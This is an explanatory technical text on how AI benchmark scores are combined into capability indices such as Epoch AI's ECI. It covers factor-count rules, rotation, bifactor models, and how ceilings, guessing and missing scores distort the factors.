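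Capability estimates convert linearly to ECI scores. In the fit that Ho and colleagues published in December 2025, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 had 2.65. That gap of 0.84 corresponds to 20 ECI points. GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60, which is below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by a quarter of that gap, or 5 ECI points. Since Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ECI is 130, GPT-4's in that fit would be about 125.

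Epoch AI fits all models together, so a new score for one model can change the ECI of another whose own results have stayed the same. An early version of the index, based on 147 models and 39 benchmarks, gave OpenAI's o3 at high effort an ECI of 144.3. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, o3 was at 147.1, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5. According to the same page, the frontier had grown by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the revision equals more than two months of progress. Part of the change may come from how Epoch AI treats effort settings, because the early table listed them separately and the later one had a single row for o3. ECI values are therefore hard to compare without their dates.

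In 2026 Epoch AI also changed how it fits the curve, but kept the curve itself the same. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the change gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. The old method searched for one best value of each capability, whereas the new one produces a range of plausible values, each with a probability. Epoch AI publishes the average of that range as the ECI, along with a 90% interval. The two anchor models have no interval because the scale fixes their positions, and every other model's interval shows how uncertain its position is relative to theirs.

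The new model also expects smaller errors when the predicted score is near 0% or 100%. Each benchmark has its own noise level σⱼ, and the expected spread of scores around a predicted score μ is 2σⱼ√(μ(1 − μ)). With σⱼ at 0.1, the spread is 10 percentage points when the prediction is 50%, but only 4.4 points when it is 95%. A 5-point error is therefore more surprising near the top of the scale than in the middle, so scores close to the maximum can have more influence than they had under least squares. Epoch AI replaces perfect scores with 99.9% because the distribution it uses does not allow 100%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, found that the choice of replacement value affects the index.

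### A prediction with numbers

Epoch AI's methodology, as of December 2026, gives two benchmarks the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. The slope is 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

GPT-5 is at 150 by definition, which is 4.6 points above both benchmarks. For ARC-AGI, 0.21 × 4.6 is 0.966, and 1/(1 + e^(−0.966)) is 0.72. For WeirdML, 0.08 × 4.6 is 0.368, which gives 0.59. The curve therefore predicts 72% on the first and 59% on the second. The table extends the calculation to other models:

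| ECI | Expected score on ARC-AGI | Expected score on WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 25% | 39% |
| 145 | 48% | 49% |
| 150 | 72% | 59% |
| 166 | 99% | 84% |

The last row uses the November 2026 value for GPT-6 Astra from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, which also reports separate indices for those two subjects.

Inverting the curve shows how precisely a score measures capability. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes each benchmark as an instrument whose precision depends on its slope, difficulty and noise. At GPT-5's level, a difference of 5 percentage points corresponds to about 1.2 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 2.6 on WeirdML. If both benchmarks had the same noise, ARC-AGI would measure GPT-5's capability about twice as precisely. At an ECI of 166, however, ARC-AGI would barely be able to distinguish between models.

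### What would count against a single scale

The fitting procedure assigns every model a capability, regardless of the pattern in the scores. If success in mathematics were unrelated to success in vision, the procedure would still rank the models, probably by some compromise between the two. Evidence for a general factor therefore comes from how well the ECI's single number predicts scores, not from the existence of the ECI.

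Because all the slopes are positive, the curve predicts that a model with a higher capability will have a higher expected score on every benchmark. Chance will produce some exceptions, but the prediction fails if one group of models is reliably better at coding and another at vision, because no single ordering of the models can be right for both.

By this standard, the scale does fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that predicted scores had an average R² of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 0.81 on those with more than 40. These figures are somewhat inflated because each model's capability estimate was based partly on the scores it was then used to predict. The estimated rate of progress was also stable. Across 100 fits that each left out a random selection of benchmarks, the median growth in capability was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 for the full set.

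The exceptions follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a benchmark that uses images, Gemini models beat their predictions and several Claude models fell short. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that developers specialise. Epoch AI's early table contains a clearer case, with three models that had almost exactly the same ECI:

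| Model | ECI in the early version | Score on OTIS Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025 preview) | 138.57 | 73% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 138.58 | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 138.59 | 40% |

The index predicts the same score for all three. The first and the last are 33 points apart, far more than the typical error of about 10 points in Ho and colleagues' fit.

Humans do not fit the single ordering. In *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab notes that most people solve nearly all the puzzles in ARC-AGI but score close to chance on graduate-level science questions, whereas many models do the opposite. The lab replaced the single capability with four and added human groups to the table as test-takers. The four-dimensional version predicted scores left out of the fit much better than the one-dimensional version did. Some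 of that advantage may come from the human groups, whose profiles differ so much from the models'. The data were also too sparse to settle what the four dimensions are. Only 6% of the cells had scores, and repeated runs produced different axes until the researchers added assumptions about how people rank and how each new release compares with the last.

A single scale can predict scores well and still be unreliable for detecting changes in the speed of progress. Ho and colleagues' data also show the acceleration of April 2024. But when they ran their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one in an average of 38% of cases. Which distances on the scale count as equal also depends on the chosen curve. Stretching the top half of the scale and adjusting the curve to match would make recent progress look faster without changing any predicted score. Epoch AI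 describes the ECI as linear, so that a gain from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but that holds only if the S-shaped curve is the right one.

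## How many factors are there, and does rotation change the answer?

Researchers have found from one to eight factors in the benchmark scores of language models. The number depends on which benchmarks they include and which rule they use to count factors. Researchers also have to choose the direction of the axes, which the scores don't determine, and that choice changes what the factors look like.

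### Rules for keeping factors

Three common rules for choosing the number of factors use eigenvalues. A component's eigenvalue is the amount of variance it captures. Each standardised benchmark has a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues average 1. In Zhu's 12-benchmark table, the first two eigenvalues are 9.53 and 0.91.

Kaiser's rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, because such a factor explains more variance than a single benchmark contributes. But even in random data, some eigenvalues exceed 1 by chance. According to *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention*, the rule regularly keeps too many factors for this reason.

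In the scree test, the analyst plots the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and keeps the factors before the bend, where the steep drop turns into a gentle slope. If the plot has no clear bend, two analysts can reasonably keep different numbers of factors.

Parallel analysis replaces the fixed threshold of 1 with thresholds calculated from random data. The analyst generates perhaps 100 tables of random numbers, each the same size as the real table, and calculates their eigenvalues. The first real eigenvalue has to exceed the 95th percentile of the first eigenvalues from the random tables. The second is compared with the second random eigenvalues in the same way, and so on until one fails. *On the Relevance of Assumptions Associated with Classical Factor Analytic Approaches* tested three rules on simulated data with four true factors and 200 test-takers. Parallel analysis recovered the right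 number most consistently. The scree test usually found four, but its results varied a lot. Kaiser's rule gave too many or too few, depending on how the factors were extracted.

Information criteria compare whole models instead of single eigenvalues. The best known is the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = m ln n − 2 ln L

Here m is the number of quantities the model estimates, n is the number of rows, and L is the likelihood, which measures how probable the observed scores are under the fitted model. Lower values of the criterion are better. An extra factor raises m, so it has to improve the likelihood enough to outweigh the penalty for a larger m, but it doesn't have to explain any minimum share of the variance.

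In Zhu's data, parallel analysis gave thresholds of 1.79 for the first eigenvalue and 1.57 for the second. Parallel analysis, Kaiser's rule and the scree test all supported keeping one factor, but a four-factor model had the best BIC.

Part of this disagreement comes from the size of the general factor. Its eigenvalue of 9.53 leaves only 2.47 for the other 11 components combined. A second factor would need 64% of that remainder to pass parallel analysis, and 40% to pass Kaiser's rule. Testing more models would not help much, because it would only lower the parallel analysis threshold towards 1, the threshold in Kaiser's rule. So although the result is good evidence that one factor is much larger than the rest, it is weak evidence that there are no others.

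Prediction is a fairer test for small factors. Zhu predicted each of four work-related benchmarks from the other 11, first using their average and then using several factors. The average explained 77.1% of the variance in scores left out of the fit, and three factors explained 80.8%. Using two factors reduced squared error by 0.021, using four reduced it by 0.058, and adding a fifth barely changed the result. Using three factors also reduced the error for the other eight benchmarks, by an average of 0.048.

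These gains appeared with linear regression methods but reversed with two decision-tree methods, though the tree methods predicted less accurately whichever inputs they used. The extra factors may also come partly from near-duplicate tests, since the predictors of one Terminal-Bench score included a harder version of Terminal-Bench.

### The battery changes the count

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found the highest number of factors, eight, in *From Benchmarks to Skills*. They scored 60 models on 44 tasks, including paraphrase detection, news summaries, medical questions and graduate-level science. They named the factors general language understanding, fine-grained entailment, long-document comprehension, instruction following, specialist knowledge, social and ethical judgment, precision, and graduate-level reasoning.

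A battery this broad can contain more factors than one made up of hard questions and programming problems. Maimon and colleagues also used a lenient rule to choose the number of factors, combining Kaiser's threshold (eigenvalues above 1) with a target of 85% of the variance. Even purely random scores for 60 models and 44 tasks would produce more than a dozen eigenvalues above 1, the largest being about 3.

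Some of the eight factors are much better supported than others. Eight tasks load on long-document comprehension at 0.79 or more, whereas the strongest loading on social and ethical judgment is 0.38, which accounts for only 14% of that task's variance. Grading may also have influenced the factors, because a language model marked the 19 tasks with free-form answers, and tasks that share a grader can correlate for that reason alone.

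The researchers checked how stable the solution was. When they removed 30% of the models at random, all eight factors reappeared with their axes turned by less than 14 degrees. Removing single tasks turned the axes by at most 2.4 degrees. With six or seven factors, some skills merged or disappeared, and with nine or ten, the extra factors were redundant. These checks are decent evidence that the eight-factor description doesn't depend on a few models. They are weaker evidence that eight is the right number, because they all drew on the same tasks, and a different set could add or remove a skill.

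Parallel analysis has also given different numbers of factors for different batteries. It kept one factor for the ten benchmarks that Haznitrama and colleagues analysed, but five for Kearns's data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor explained almost 70% of the variance in a large set of individual answers, and that parallel analysis allowed up to three. For prediction, two factors did better than three in some tests, and more than three did better in others.

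*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applied several rules for choosing the number of factors to eight safety benchmarks. One version of parallel analysis kept two factors and another kept three. A measure of absolute misfit did not meet its usual standard with any number of factors, and the researchers concluded only that there were at least two. The average correlation across the eight benchmarks was 0.10, so the strong positive manifold in capability scores does not extend to every kind of benchmark.

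| Study | Scores analysed | Rule | Factors kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 12 benchmarks | Kaiser, scree, parallel analysis | 1 |
| Zhu | the same 12 | BIC | 4 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 10 benchmarks | parallel analysis | 1 |
| *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* | 8 safety benchmarks | two versions of parallel analysis | 2 or 3 |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* | answers to individual questions | parallel analysis | up to 3 |
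| Kearns | Open LLM Leaderboard | parallel analysis | 5 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 44 tasks | Kaiser and 85% of variance | 8 |

Some researchers skip these rules. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) used three factors because that solution stayed stable and interpretable when the researchers split the data at random. They named the factors quantitative reasoning, procedural common sense and resistance to misconceptions. The last depends mainly on TruthfulQA and would probably disappear without that benchmark.

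### What rotation does

Suppose an analyst has chosen a two-factor model for two coding benchmarks and two history benchmarks. The coding benchmarks load at 0.8 on the first factor and 0.3 on the second, and the history benchmarks load at 0.8 and −0.3. The natural interpretation is a general factor plus a smaller one that separates models better at coding from models better at history.

The analyst can rotate both axes by 45 degrees. Each benchmark's new loadings are then the sum and the difference of its old ones, divided by √2. The coding benchmarks load (0.8 + 0.3)/√2 = 0.78 on the first new factor and (0.8 − 0.3)/√2 = 0.35 on the second. The history benchmarks load 0.35 on the first and 0.78 on the second. A coding factor and a history factor have replaced the general factor.

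Rotation does not change the fit. With two uncorrelated factors, the predicted correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings on the first factor plus the product of their loadings on the second. For a coding and a history benchmark, the original axes give 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.55. The rotated axes give 0.78 × 0.35 + 0.35 × 0.78, which is also 0.55 if the loadings are not rounded first. Both versions predict 0.73 for two benchmarks of the same kind, so no amount of data on these four benchmarks could show which version is right.

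An orthogonal rotation keeps the factors uncorrelated, while an oblique rotation lets them correlate. With an oblique rotation, the analyst can point one axis straight at the coding benchmarks and the other at the history benchmarks. Each benchmark then loads at 0.85 on its own factor and at zero on the other, and the two factors correlate at 0.75. The general factor is still present, now as the correlation between the two factors.

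The choice of rotation affects how people read published results. Zhu removed the trend with release date, extracted three factors, and used an oblique rotation, which showed two pairs of factors correlated at 0.67 and 0.72. An orthogonal rotation would have hidden these correlations by spreading the shared variance over separate axes.

Maimon and colleagues kept their eight skills uncorrelated, so any general ability in their data is probably spread over several of them. They compared the skills with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of model answers. Across 13 models, the ratings correlated at 0.73 with the average of the eight skill scores and at about 0.86 with the plain average of the task scores. The skill average may do worse because it gives a narrow skill, such as social judgment, as much weight as broad language understanding.

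### Hierarchical and bifactor models

A model can combine a general factor with group factors in two ways. In a hierarchical model, the general factor affects the group factors, and only the group factors affect the benchmarks directly. In a bifactor model, each benchmark depends directly on both the general factor and one group factor, and the general factor is uncorrelated with the group factors.

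The coding and history example shows how a hierarchical model works. The oblique factors correlate at 0.75, which a higher general factor could explain if each group factor loaded on it at √0.75, or 0.87. *Regularized Exploratory Bifactor Analysis With Small Sample Sizes* describes the Schmid–Leiman transformation, which converts this hierarchy into loadings for each benchmark. The general loading is 0.85 × 0.87, or 0.74. The general factor leaves 0.25 of the variance in each group factor unexplained, so the group loading is 0.85 × √0.25, or 0.42.

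The same four benchmarks now have four descriptions with identical fit:

| Description | Loadings of each coding benchmark | Loadings of each history benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| General factor and a contrast | 0.80 and 0.30 | 0.80 and −0.30 |
| Two uncorrelated group factors | 0.78 and 0.35 | 0.35 and 0.78 |
| Two group factors correlated at 0.75 | 0.85 and 0 | 0 and 0.85 |
| General factor and two group factors | 0.74 general, 0.42 coding | 0.74 general, 0.42 history |

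The general factor explains 64% of each benchmark's variance in the first row and 55% in the last. The two middle rows have no general factor.

Hierarchical and bifactor models differ once a group has several benchmarks. In a hierarchical model, general ability affects scores on a benchmark only through its group factor, so the ratio of the general loading to the group loading must be the same for every benchmark in the group (here, 0.74 to 0.42). Of the two, only a bifactor model lets this ratio vary, so it can represent a coding benchmark that mostly tests careful reading and might load at 0.8 on the general factor but only 0.1 on coding.

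This flexibility helps bifactor models fit the data. In human test batteries, *The Bifactor Model Fits Better Than the Higher-Order Model* reports that they fit better than hierarchical models in more than 90% of comparisons. The reason is less clear, and *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* considers three explanations. The bifactor structure may be true, the usual measures of fit may favour it even when a hierarchical model produced the data, or the data may come from a network in which abilities support one another directly without a general factor.

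### Six structures compared on over 4,000 models

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison for AI models in *AI Cartography*. They used the answers that more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard gave to individual questions from six benchmarks. The benchmarks were MMLU-Pro (knowledge), IFEval (following instructions), BIG-Bench Hard (varied hard tasks), MuSR (multi-step reasoning about stories), GPQA (graduate-level science) and the hardest level of MATH (competition problems). Analyzing all the questions at once was impractical, so they analyzed 400 small samples of questions and combined the results.

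They specified six structures in advance and fitted each to every sample. The simplest had a single general factor. Another had six uncorrelated factors, one per benchmark, which is roughly the assumption behind a leaderboard that reports six separate scores. A third let those six factors correlate freely. The others were a hierarchical model, a bifactor model, and a bifactor model whose group factors could also correlate.

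In the table, RMSEA and CFI describe how well a structure reproduces the correlations between questions. RMSEA measures misfit, and values up to 0.06 conventionally count as close fit. CFI measures improvement over a model with no correlations, and 0.95 is the usual threshold. AUC measures how well a structure predicts held-out answers. It is the chance that the fitted structure gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5.

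| Structure | RMSEA | CFI | Change in CFI after shuffling | Held-out AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated factors | 0.09 | 0.344 | −0.231 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.760 | – | 0.90 |
| Hierarchical | 0.05 | 0.803 | −0.025 | 0.94 |
| Six correlated factors | 0.05 | 0.804 | −0.025 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | 0.05 | 0.843 | −0.046 | 0.95 |
| Bifactor with correlated groups | 0.04 | 0.886 | −0.017 | 0.77 |

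The structure with six unrelated factors misses most of the correlations, which rules out six separate things being measured by the benchmarks. It still ties for the best prediction, because a model's other answers on the same benchmark predict its next one well, even without data from the other five benchmarks. The most flexible structure fits best but predicts poorly, which is typical of overfitting. Hardy and colleagues preferred the ordinary bifactor model, which fits and predicts well.

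There is no absolute verdict on which structures fit. Every structure except the one with six unrelated factors passes the conventional threshold on RMSEA, and none passes on CFI. Those thresholds come from studies with a few hundred test-takers, so neither result means much for 4,000 models.

The shuffling column comes from a control for flexibility, in which Hardy and colleagues randomly reassigned questions to benchmarks, kept the number per benchmark the same, and refitted the structures. After shuffling, a "mathematics" factor might cover a mix of science, instruction-following and story questions. If a structure fits well because benchmarks are real groupings, shuffling should make its fit much worse.

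When the groups were meaningless, the bifactor model's CFI fell from 0.843 to 0.797, still above the 0.760 for a single general factor with no groups. Nearly half of the bifactor model's advantage (0.037 of 0.083) therefore came from having more factors to fit with. The rest depended on the real benchmark labels, so benchmarks do measure something of their own beyond general ability, though less than the raw comparison suggests.

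Benchmarks differ in how much they measure beyond general ability. Hardy and colleagues estimated the reliability of each factor in the bifactor model, which is how consistently the sampled questions measured that factor, on a scale from 0 to 1. The general factor reached 0.85. The factors specific to IFEval and MATH reached 0.68 and 0.62, but the other four were between 0.25 and 0.29. The reliability of the MMLU-Pro factor was 0.69 when it could include general ability, and 0.29 when the model separated general ability out. Larger samples of questions would raise all these figures, but their order suggests that instruction following and mathematics are the most distinct abilities in this set of benchmarks.

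Hardy and colleagues caution that bifactor models tend to exaggerate the general factor in human data. Nobody has checked whether they also do this with language model data. All six structures underestimated how strongly questions from different benchmarks were related, so each leaves out something the benchmarks share.

### Four axes that need outside help

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's four-axis version of the ECI, published in September 2026, shows the rotation problem in a much emptier table. Its curve extends the ECI's from one ability to four:

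sᵢⱼ = gⱼ + (1 − gⱼ)/(1 + e^(−(aⱼ₁θᵢ₁ + aⱼ₂θᵢ₂ + aⱼ₃θᵢ₃ + aⱼ₄θᵢ₄ − dⱼ)))

Here θᵢ₁ to θᵢ₄ are the four abilities of test-taker i, which may be a model or a group of humans. The four values of a are the benchmark's loadings, d is its difficulty, and g is the score that guessing would produce. Because the abilities are added together, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The lab also tried a version in which a benchmark required all its skills at once, but the fitting procedure did not converge.

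All the loadings have to be positive, which limits how far the axes can turn but doesn't fix their position. In the coding and history example, the axes could still turn through about 49 degrees. Because the table is only 6% full, with about six scores for the average test-taker, many different arrangements of abilities and loadings fit the data equally well, and the first runs produced two different sets of axes.

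The lab then added two assumptions. One ranks the human groups, so that a domain expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist on every axis, and a committee is at least as good as one of its members. With this ranking alone, the runs still disagreed. The other assumption is that each release in a model family probably improves on the last, by more if the gap between them is longer, although the scores can overrule this. With both in place, all ten runs found the same four axes:

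- Fluid intelligence, which depends mainly on abstract and visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI.
- Scientific knowledge and reasoning, which depends on GPQA, on questions about hazardous biology and chemistry, and on the research-level mathematics of FrontierMath.
- Agentic capabilities, which depends on long tasks, including the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index and the software problems in SWE-Bench Pro.
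- Legacy question answering, which depends on older tests such as OpenBookQA and BoolQ.

To compare versions, the lab estimated how well each would predict scores left out of the fit. For each version, it added up the logarithms of the probability densities assigned to the true values of those scores, so a higher total means better predictions.

| Version | Total relative to the final version | Did the runs agree on the axes? |
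|---|---|---|
| One axis | −1,000 ± 33 | yes, trivially |
| Three axes, both assumptions | −191 ± 14 | no |
| Four axes, no extra assumptions | −107 ± 18 | no |
| Four axes, human ranking only | −109 ± 17 | no |
| Four axes, both assumptions | 0 | yes |

Going from one axis to four gained roughly 890 points before the lab added either assumption. The assumptions that made the runs agree gained only another 107. So the scores are strong evidence for several dimensions over one, at least in a table that includes humans, but much weaker evidence for these particular four. Someone with different beliefs about how model families improve might have ended up with other axes and predicted almost as well.

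The ten runs agreed on the axes but not on everyone's position along them. Four runs placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently on the agentic axis than the other six did. Both placements explained the scores equally well, but the lab's forecasts of when models will overtake human experts differed by months or years depending on which placement was used.

The legacy axis has a different weakness. Nobody had run the eight benchmarks that most purely define it on any model released after mid-2024. Current models' positions on it are inferred from the assumption that newer releases improve, rather than measured, so the axis may partly reflect when these tests went out of use.

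### What holds under every choice

Two findings hold across rules, rotations and datasets. In the capability batteries, one dimension is much larger than any other. At least one further dimension also carries real information, because models with several factors predicted unseen scores better than a single factor did in Zhu's linear regressions, the bifactor comparison and the four-axis model. Those studies used different benchmarks and methods, so they are unlikely to all share the same error.

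The exact number of factors, their names and the size of the general factor are less robust, which affects claims about trends. In the coding and history example, if a new model gains 1 unit on the general factor and 0.5 on the contrast between coding and history, its predicted scores rise by 0.95 standard deviations in coding and 0.65 in history.

With two uncorrelated group factors, the same model gains 1.06 units on the coding factor and 0.35 on the history factor, so coding ability seems to be growing three times as fast. With the correlated factors, the gains are 1.11 and 0.76, a ratio of about one and a half. Both versions predict the same benchmark scores, so a claim that one factor is growing faster than another is only as good as the reason for choosing those axes. But a claim that coding scores rose by 0.95 and history scores by 0.65 can be checked against the benchmarks.

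## What do ceilings, floors and missing scores do to the factors?

Benchmark scores cannot go below 0% or above 100%, and most cells in a large score matrix are empty. Both facts change the correlations between benchmarks and can produce a factor that doesn't correspond to any ability.

### How one ability can look like two

The ECI relates capability to benchmark scores with an S-shaped curve, so the same gain in capability raises a score by many percentage points in the middle of the curve and very few at either end. If a benchmark has a slope of 1, one more unit of capability raises a score from 50% to 73% in the middle, but only from 98.2% to 99.3% near the top.

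An ordinary correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. When two benchmarks differ in difficulty, their scores follow a bent line, even if they measure the same thing. Imagine five models and three benchmarks that all measure one ability without error:

| Capability of the model | Easy benchmark (difficulty −3) | Medium benchmark (difficulty 0) | Hard benchmark (difficulty 3) |
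|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 26.9% | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| −2 | 73.1% | 11.9% | 0.7% |
| 0 | 95.3% | 50.0% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 99.3% | 88.1% | 26.9% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 98.2% | 73.1% |

All three benchmarks rank the models in the same order. Yet the easy and hard benchmarks correlate at only 0.56, because the weak models' scores differ mainly on the easy benchmark and the strong models' scores mainly on the hard one. The easy and hard benchmarks each correlate at 0.84 with the medium one.

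A single factor can't reproduce these numbers. The formula gives the medium benchmark a loading of √(0.84 × 0.84/0.56), or 1.12, which would mean the factor explains more than 100% of its variance. An analyst would have to add a second factor even though one ability produced the scores. In a battery of two such easy benchmarks and two hard ones, the first principal component would explain 78% of the variance, and the second, which contrasts the easy benchmarks with the hard ones, would explain the other 22%.

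Psychologists call this a difficulty factor because it groups tests by how hard they are rather than by what they measure. George Ferguson described the problem in 1941 for human mental tests. It is easy to miss in sets of AI benchmarks because difficulty tends to vary with content. The easy benchmarks are mostly old tests of common sense and reading, while the hard ones involve research mathematics or long tasks, so a difficulty factor can be mistaken for "reasoning" or "agentic skill".

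Low loadings can have the same cause. Humanity's Last Exam had the lowest loading in Haznitrama and colleagues' analysis. It may require something the other nine benchmarks don't, but it is also very hard, and a test on which many models score near zero would have a low loading whatever its content. Krakauer's average correlation fell to 0.43 among the four newest models, and ceilings could produce some of that fall without any change in how abilities relate to one another.

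A battery with easy and hard tests in each subject can distinguish residual factors that reflect content from those that reflect difficulty. If an easy coding test shares a residual factor with a hard coding test, the factor probably reflects content, but if it shares one with an easy history test instead, that factor more likely reflects difficulty.

### Logits, ranks and perfect scores

The logit transformation straightens the curve. In the example, each model's logit on each benchmark is exactly its capability minus the benchmark's difficulty, so every correlation becomes 1 and the difficulty factor disappears. Ranks also give correlations of 1, but ranking gives the step from 99.3% to 99.9% on the easy benchmark the same weight as the step from 26.9% to 73.1%. With real scores, the first step could easily be noise.

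Logits fail at the extremes because a score of 100% has an infinite logit. Analysts therefore clip perfect scores to a slightly lower value. Clipping to 99% gives a logit of 4.6, and clipping to 99.9% gives 6.9. The difference of 2.3 between these two arbitrary choices is as large as that between scores of 50% and 91%.

Short tests make this worse. On a 30-question exam, 29 correct answers give a logit of 3.4. If the analyst clips perfect scores to 99.9%, getting the last question right adds another 3.5. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the counts of both correct and wrong answers before taking the logit. A perfect score then gives a logit of 4.1 on 30 questions and 7.6 on 1,000, because the longer test provides stronger evidence.

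The ECI, which clips perfect scores to 99.9%, has a milder form of the problem. The table shows how the choice of clipping value affects a model with a single perfect score, on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21. The last column uses the beta distribution with which Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes noise in scores, and assumes noise of 10 percentage points in the middle of the scale.

| Value used in place of 100% | Logit | Points above the benchmark's difficulty, inverting the curve | Points above the benchmark's difficulty, best fit with beta noise |
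|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.6 | 22 | 17 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 33 | 21 |
| 99.99% | 9.2 | 44 | 23 |

The beta distribution makes the effect of clipping much smaller, because it treats a near-perfect score as partly luck. But moving from 99% to 99.9% still adds about 4 ECI points, more than three months of progress at the frontier's recent rate of 14 points a year. A real model's other scores would limit this increase, so its published ECI should usually change less, though Tim H found in November 2026 that the effect doesn't disappear. Epoch AI gives no results for other clipping values in its account of the method.

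Epoch AI requires each model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90%, so no model's ECI is based only on extreme scores. It keeps the extreme scores of models that meet this requirement.

### Guessing and wrong answer keys

Multiple-choice tests have a floor above zero. A model that knows nothing should still get about 25% on questions with four options. The usual correction estimates the share of questions a model really knows:

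k = (p − g)/(1 − g)

Here p is the observed score and g is the chance of guessing correctly. With four options, a score of 25% becomes 0%, 40% becomes 20%, and 62.5% becomes 50%.

This correction subtracts one constant and divides by another, so it has no effect on ordinary correlations. It does affect logits and fitted curves. When very weak models all score about 25%, a curve that falls to zero can only fit their scores by becoming too shallow.

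Correcting for guessing doesn't remove the luck in low scores. On a 200-question test with four options per question, pure guessing produces a standard error of 3 percentage points, which the correction increases to 4, so differences between weak models may be mostly chance. The correction also makes some scores negative, and a negative score has no logit. On GPQA Diamond, for example, skilled people from outside the field scored 22%, which becomes −4%.

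Errors in the answer key create a ceiling below 100%. If 5% of the listed answers are wrong, a perfect model scores about 95%. The ECI's curve rises to 100%, so on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, a 95% score would place the model only 14 points above the benchmark's difficulty, however capable it was. A curve could include a maximum score as well as a guessing floor, but the maximum would be hard to estimate because a real ceiling is hard to tell apart from a temporary one until stronger models arrive.

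### How quickly a benchmark loses precision

The uncertainty in a model's capability is the noise in its score divided by the steepness of the curve. At a predicted score μ, the steepness is aμ(1 − μ), where a is the benchmark's slope. The steepness is a/4 at 50% but only about a/21 at 95%, so the same noise creates 5.3 times as much uncertainty at the higher score.

On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a score of 50% would place a model at an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75. A score of 95% would place it at 176, give or take 4. These figures assume constant noise, but real scores tend to vary less near the ends of the scale. Epoch AI now assumes that noise shrinks there, which makes the uncertainty at 95% only 2.3 times that at 50%. This ratio may be too low, because errors in an answer key do not shrink as models improve.

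A benchmark's slope determines how long it stays useful. According to Epoch AI, the expected score rises from 20% to 80% over about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. At 14 points a year, the frontier crosses ARC-AGI's range in about eleven months and WeirdML's in two and a half years. This agrees with Epoch AI's observation that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

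### How many benchmarks are saturated

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks and found high saturation in 29 of them, including 14 where it was very high. They compared the best score on each benchmark, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

S = exp(−((s₁ − s₅)/SE)²)

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. The index S is near 1 when that difference is small compared with SE. A value of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation, and 0.9 or more as very high.

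The saturation index depends heavily on the choice of standard error. The usual formula divides by the number of questions, but Akhtar and colleagues divided by the square root of that number to stop the largest test sets from dominating the results. If the top score on a 400-question benchmark is 92% and the fifth is 89%, their formula gives an index of 0.90, which is very high saturation, while the usual standard error gives 0.12, which is low.

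Their own check showed the same sensitivity. When they switched to the usual formula, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same one of five saturation bands. The order is therefore much more reliable than the count of 29.

The index also doesn't distinguish top models that all score near the ceiling from top models that all score low. If the top five models scored between 9% and 12% on the same 400 questions, the index would be 0.91, almost the same as for scores between 89% and 92%. Akhtar and colleagues call the low-score case stagnation, and they note that such a benchmark may separate models again after a technical advance. In both cases the differences between those five models are mostly noise, so the immediate effect on a factor analysis is similar.

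Saturation affected 43% of benchmarks less than two years old and 55% of those more than five years old, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. Larger test sets had less saturation, but this is partly due to the formula, because more questions mean a smaller standard error. The study found no difference in saturation between public and private test sets, but it included only four private benchmarks, so it could have missed a large difference.

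A saturated benchmark can still have a high loading in a table that covers many years, because it separates old models from new ones well. The loading may fall sharply if the analysis includes only current models. A reader who wants to know what a benchmark reveals about today's best models needs the loading from that narrower analysis.

### Why scores are missing

Testers rarely run old benchmarks on new models, because the scores would be near 100%, or hard benchmarks on weak models, because the scores would be near zero. In the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI staff also said they tend to prioritize frontier models, so their coverage of smaller models is less complete. So whether a score exists depends on a model's capability and release date, which also influence the score.

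The table that Epoch AI published with an early version of the index includes the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K, FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME. It has GSM8K scores for 41 models, the latest released in September 2024. None of these models has a FrontierMath score, so the correlation between the two benchmarks can't be calculated. Five of them have OTIS Mock AIME scores, and across those five the correlation with GSM8K is −0.11.

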